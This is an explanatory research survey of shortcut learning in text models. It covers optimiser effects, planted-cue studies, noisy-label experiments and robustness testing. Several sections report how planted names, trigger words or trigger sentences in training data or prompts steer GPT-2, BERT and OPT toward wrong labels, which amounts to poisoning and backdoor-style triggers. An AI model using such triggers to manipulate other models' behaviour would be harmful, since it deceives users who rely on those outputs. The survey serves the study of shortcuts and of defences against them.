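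| Setting (n_s, n_f, n_d, m) | SGD, first step | Adam, first step | Less sensitive pure predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 5, 1, 16) | Decisive, 144 to 1 | Decisive, 3 to 1 | Decisive |
| (1, 17, 7, 20) | Frequent, 2.45 to 1 | Frequent, 7 to 1 | Frequent |
| (1, 32, 7, 36), actual lead 6 | Neither | Frequent, 6 to 1 | Frequent |
| (1, 17, 7, 80) | Decisive, 1.6 to 1 | Frequent, 7 to 1 | Frequent |
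| (3, 17, 7, 20) | Decisive, 3.7 to 1 | Frequent, 2.3 to 1 | Neither |

Wherever sensitivity favours one of the predictors in this table, Adam's first step favours the same one. A transformer trained with Adam could therefore appear to have a low-sensitivity bias when the optimiser is actually the cause. The last setting would separate the two explanations, because a low-sensitivity bias gives no reason to expect different results from different optimisers.

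Later in training, Adam could also help the decisive tokens. *The emergence of sparse attention* reports that attention takes much longer to find the relevant token with SGD than with Adam. If Adam makes attention selective before the values fit the data, softmax could concentrate on a decisive token and cancel the frequent tokens' early advantage.

Adam may also matter for words that are rare in the training set, though the two-cue data contain none. According to *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models* (2024), SGD makes slow progress when rare classes account for a large part of the data, and Adam is less affected. In next-word prediction, those classes are the rare words to be predicted. If the same applies to rare words in the input, a model trained with Adam would learn to rely on a decisive word that occurs in only a few reviews sooner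 than one trained with SGD.

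## When is the less sensitive predictor the shortcut?

The less sensitive predictor is the shortcut whenever the designer wanted the model to use the other cue. Sensitivity describes how a rule's output changes when one token changes. Whether the rule is correct depends on what the designer means by the label, which can't be determined from training examples that fit both cues.

### Four cases

The intended cue can be decisive or frequent, and the less sensitive predictor may or may not use it. The table gives an invented example of each of the four combinations. In all of them, both cues agree with the label on every training text.

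| | Less sensitive predictor uses the intended cue | Less sensitive predictor uses the shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| **Intended cue is decisive** | Reviews state their verdict three times, and the mild words, which mostly describe the plot, lean only slightly towards one label. | A moderator wants to catch threats. Each threatening comment contains one threat and a great many angry words. |
| **Intended cue is frequent** | Reviews are full of one-sided opinions, and each mentions once an actor who appears only in well-rated or only in badly rated films. | Opinions in each review are closely balanced, and the name of a studio that happens to track the ratings appears three times. |

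In the moderator's case, the less sensitive predictor lets through a politely worded threat. In the studio's case, it rates a bad film as good if the right studio made it.

Real tasks differ in the same way. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) point out in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* that a single toxic phrase makes a comment toxic, whereas a film review's label depends on its dominant sentiment. A bias towards rules that still work when one word is removed should therefore suit film reviews better than comment moderation.

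A single negation can reverse the meaning of a review. In "Warm, funny, sharp and moving it is not", the positive words win the vote 4 to 0, and no single replacement can overturn that. But the review is unfavourable, and changing "not" to "indeed" would make it favourable. Strictly, "not" isn't a decisive token, because it occurs in both kinds of review and its effect depends on the words around it. Language models can also miss negation. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) studies methods that change single facts in a trained model. After a model is edited to give English as Danielle Darrieux's mother language, it also completes "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not" with "English".

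The two main settings of the two-cue experiment contain all four cases. The less sensitive predictor uses e1 and e2 in the 3–2 setting and takes a vote in the 12–5 setting. The vector for e1 is the same whether it stands for "masterpiece" or for the name of a studio, so the gradients and final weights are the same too. Training therefore cannot reveal which predictor is the shortcut. A pretrained model starts with different vectors for the two words and may treat them differently, but those vectors don't indicate which predictor the designer intended either.

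The flipped-token test has the same limit. A model that follows the decisive tokens scores 0%. That is a failure if the tokens are studio names, but if the test replaces "masterpiece" with "travesty", the review's verdict has arguably changed and the model's answers are sensible. Someone has to read the altered reviews and label them again to find out whether the model uses the right cue.

### Planted words in real text

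Researchers can set up such conflicts in real text by planting a cue. Bastings and colleagues did this with two film-review datasets and a collection of Wikipedia comments, enlarging each by 20% with examples in which made-up tokens determined the label. In the simplest version, one token meant label 0 and another meant label 1. Another version also required a third token, and in the last, the order of two tokens determined the label.

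BERT and an LSTM learned all of these rules, with at least 99.7% accuracy on texts where only the planted tokens predicted the label. Models trained without the planted examples scored 50% on the same texts. Learning the shortcut lowered accuracy on ordinary texts by at most 0.6 percentage points on average, so a standard test would have missed it. BERT learned these rules even though changing a single token can make any of them fail. But the experiment doesn't show a preference for such rules, because the labels of the planted examples didn't depend on the rest of the text, and a model had to use the planted tokens to fit them.

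A successor comes closer to a free choice. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, put one actor's name into some positive film reviews and another actor's name into some negative ones. The names appeared in only about 0.3% of 24,862 training reviews. The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-2 and swapped names in the test reviews, with these accuracies:

| Test reviews | Name planted in positive reviews | Original name | Name planted in negative reviews |
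|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 97% | 84% | 54% |
| Negative | 33% | 70% | 87% |

When 1% of the training reviews contained a planted name, the model misclassified every review whose name pointed to the wrong label. Accuracy on such reviews still fell by 4 points when only 0.1% of the training reviews contained a name and the name matched the label in only 80% of them.

A few attention heads in the last layers produced much of the planted names' effect by giving the names extra attention and pushing the output directly towards a label. When Eshuijs and colleagues gave the model a neutral name but copied in the internal signals that the "negative" name produces along this route, they reproduced 57% of that name's effect on positive reviews and 69% on negative ones.

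Here GPT-2 learned a fragile shortcut, a name that appears only once and can be removed with a single edit. This result is compatible with a bias toward less sensitive predictors, because the planted name always indicated the correct label when it appeared, while the model was right on only 77% of reviews with their original names. But it shows that such a bias, if GPT-2 has one, gives little protection when the shortcut is the more accurate cue.

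Language models can also pick up planted cues without training, from labelled examples in a prompt. In *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners*, Tang, Kong and colleagues (2023) added a trigger to the prompt's examples of one label, and then to test texts with the other label. When the trigger was a common word, the accuracy of GPT-2 large on one film-review dataset fell from 63% to 22%, far below chance.

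The evidence is mixed for their conclusion that larger models rely on shortcuts more. On average across three review datasets, the trigger word lowered the scores of the four OPT models by 10, 6, 9 and 20 points, in order of size from 1.3 to 13 billion parameters. A trigger sentence lowered them by 30, 34, 31 and 33 points, with no clear trend.

The trigger sentence did more damage than the trigger word in every OPT comparison. The sentence is also the less sensitive cue, since changing one of its words leaves the others in place, but it may have done more damage simply because it is a stronger signal. Writing style also worked as a trigger, with examples in Shakespearean or biblical English, and replacing a single word cannot remove a style. *Truth over Tricks* (2025) uses language models to plant similar cues in misinformation detection, changing a text's word choice or sentiment but not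 whether it is true. If one false claim makes an article misinformation, the tone of the whole article is both the less sensitive cue and the shortcut.

### Noisy training data

In these experiments, the intended cue and the shortcut were both visible in the training data, but errors in the input can create a shortcut without any planted cue. *Trapped by simplicity* tests this on strings of bits. The researchers draw a random string, compute its label, and then flip each bit with probability p. The model trains on the noisy strings with their original labels and is tested on clean strings, so a rule that does well on the noisy strings and badly on the clean ones is a shortcut.

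Transformers passed this test for some functions. The researchers trained 300 transformers and 300 LSTMs at each noise level to compute the majority of 3 or 5 hidden bits in strings of 20 to 50 bits, using 2,000 training examples. At modest noise, the median transformer beat the best LSTM. With 5,000 examples, some transformers still learned the parity of 4 bits out of 20 from noisy strings, while LSTMs almost never did.

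For parity, and for majorities of an odd number of bits, the best way to predict the label from noisy bits is to apply the function itself. This isn't true of most functions. Suppose the label is +1 only if three particular bits are all +1, and each bit flips with probability 25%. Even when all three noisy bits are +1, the chance that the clean bits were too is 0.75³, or about 42%. The best guess is therefore −1 for every string, a rule with a sensitivity of 0.

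The paper proves a general version. For a random function of many bits, the expected sensitivity of the best predictor under noise, divided by the number of bits, is approximately

(1/π) × arccos( 2p(1 − p) / (p² + (1 − p)²) )

Without noise, the best predictor's sensitivity is 0.5, the same as the random function's. It falls to 0.43 when 10% of the bits flip, 0.34 at 20% and 0.24 at 30%. These are averages, and the researchers also found functions for which noise makes the best predictor more sensitive.

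They then trained transformers on 3,200 random functions of 5 to 7 bits, hidden in strings of 10 bits, with flip rates up to 30%. The models came close to the best possible accuracy on noisy strings. They learned the true function only when its sensitivity and its accuracy on noisy data were close to those of the best predictor. This doesn't isolate a bias toward low sensitivity, because any model that minimises its training error would also learn the more accurate rule.

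To separate the two explanations, the researchers looked for a function that is almost as accurate under noise as the best predictor but more sensitive. They chose one that returns 1 when exactly three or four of eight bits are 1 and ignores the other six bits in the string. At a flip rate of 20%, the best predictor also returns 1 when exactly two of the eight bits are 1. The values below follow from the chosen function's definition.

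| | True function | Best predictor under noise |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on noisy strings | 62.0% | 62.4% |
| Accuracy on clean strings | 100% | 89.1% |
| Average sensitivity | 3.5 | 2.6 |

With 10,000 training examples, the best predictor would get about 39 more of them right than the true function, with a standard deviation of 33, so the two are hard to tell apart from the data. Over 19 runs, the transformers still moved towards the less sensitive rule, though a few came closer to the true function. The LSTMs also failed, but because they memorised the training set.

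The researchers then added a term to the training objective that rewards sensitivity:

total loss = ordinary loss − λ × (average sensitivity of the model)

(The abstract instead describes the term as a penalty on high sensitivity.) With λ near 1, most transformers moved much closer to the true function, but only a narrow range of values of λ worked. The improvement from rewarding sensitivity supports the proposed cause better than the failures alone do.

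The remedy has limits even in this toy problem. The researchers also tried a majority of four bits in which a 2–2 tie counts as 1, with a flip rate of 32%. The best predictor in that case returns 1 unless all four bits are 0, and is about 2 percentage points more accurate than the true function on noisy strings. Transformers typically failed to learn the true function for many values of λ. The experiments also require flip rates above about 10%, which may be rare in natural text, because at lower rates the best predictor is usually the true function.

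### Training for robustness

Deliberately adding noise to make a model robust can break a tie between cues in the same way. Suppose training randomly replaces some tokens with irrelevant ones. In the 3–2 setting, this changes the outcome of the frequent tokens' vote far more often than it removes all three copies of the decisive token, so the decisive token becomes the more reliable predictor. If that token is a studio's name, training for robustness has strengthened the shortcut.

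In the 12–5 setting, the same noise favours the vote, so it discourages reliance on an actor's name that appears once, and would equally discourage reliance on a threat that appears once.

Chen, Ji and Evans (2022) found a drawback of this kind in an experiment with real text. In *Balanced Adversarial Training*, they trained BERT and RoBERTa to judge whether one sentence follows from another while randomly replacing words with synonyms. They then tested the models with two attacks. One substitutes synonyms to try to change the model's answer without changing the meaning. The other replaces one word with its antonym and succeeds if the model keeps its answer even though the correct answer has changed.

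| Model and training | Synonym attack succeeds | Antonym attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, ordinary | 37% | 57% |
| BERT, random synonyms | 11% | 63% |
| BERT, both kinds of edit | 26% | 34% |
| RoBERTa, ordinary | 31% | 56% |
| RoBERTa, random synonyms | 10% | 67% |
| RoBERTa, both kinds of edit | 28% | 33% |

The rows for both kinds of edit show a method that teaches the model to represent synonyms alike and antonyms differently. This somewhat reduces protection against synonym attacks but greatly reduces missed antonyms. The trade-off also depends on the training method. A different form of training against synonym attacks lowered the attacks' success rate on BERT to 22% and left the antonym figure almost unchanged.

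Image models can become more dependent on backgrounds when they train on images altered to fool them. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, explain this with a linear model. If the model uses only the intended features, an attacker can apply the whole permitted change to them. If it also uses the background, the attacker has to divide the change between the two, which makes the model harder to fool. In one test, using backgrounds from random other classes instead of the same class lowered accuracy by 9.7% for an ordinary network and 18.9% for one with strong robustness training.

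Blur and other corruptions did not reveal this dependence because they leave the link between object and background intact. The better performance of the less sensitive vision transformers on corrupted photographs therefore does not rule out a similar dependence.

The effect is weaker when the attacker can change every feature by the same maximum amount, because a model that uses more features then doesn't force the attacker to divide a limited budget among them. Wang, Pan and Wang (2026), in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, find that training against this kind of attacker can even reduce reliance on the shortcut. In their linear models and synthetic data, this happens when the shortcut is only moderately correlated with the label, or when the intended feature is easier to separate.

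### What a robustness test can miss

A model that passes a test that changes random tokens may still depend on a shortcut. If a studio's name appears three times, replacing one token cannot remove every copy, so the measured sensitivity is 0. Ordinary test reviews rarely contain either planted actor's name, and a random replacement would almost never insert one. A test has to target the suspected cue and change every copy of it together.

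Most robustness tests also use only edits that should not change the answer. Models fail some of these tests. *perturber* (2026) records cases in which a doubled space or a typo in a science question turns a correct answer into a wrong one. But a model that ignored its input would pass every such test, so researchers also need edits that should change the answer.

Ismailov and Asanova (2025), in *Small Edits, Big Consequences*, used both types on 50 programming problems. When the researchers deleted 90% of the problem description but kept the original function name, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash still solved about 85% of the problems. (By one account of the procedure, they removed a tenth of the remaining words in each of ten rounds, which would delete only 65% of the description.) When the researchers also hid the function name, the models solved 65% of the problems. The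 name was apparently enough for the models to recognise a well-known problem.

The same models often failed to respond to changes that mattered. When the researchers swapped words such as "max" and "min", 46% of the programs still passed the tests for the original problem. The models adapted at most 54% of the time, because the programs that failed those tests include some that were simply wrong. Hiding the function name lowered the 46% to 34%, so the name made the models less responsive to a change of task as well as more robust to deletion. These models date from 2025, and newer ones may respond differently.

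Edits that change the meaning need their own control. *LexFlip* (2026) changes single words in French legal text, such as "doit" (must) to "peut" (may), to test whether automatic measures of meaning notice. The paper acknowledges that a reaction to such an edit is informative only in comparison with a paraphrase that keeps the meaning, and it does not yet include that comparison. Without it, a model that reacts to any change in wording would look as if it understood the difference between "must" and "may".
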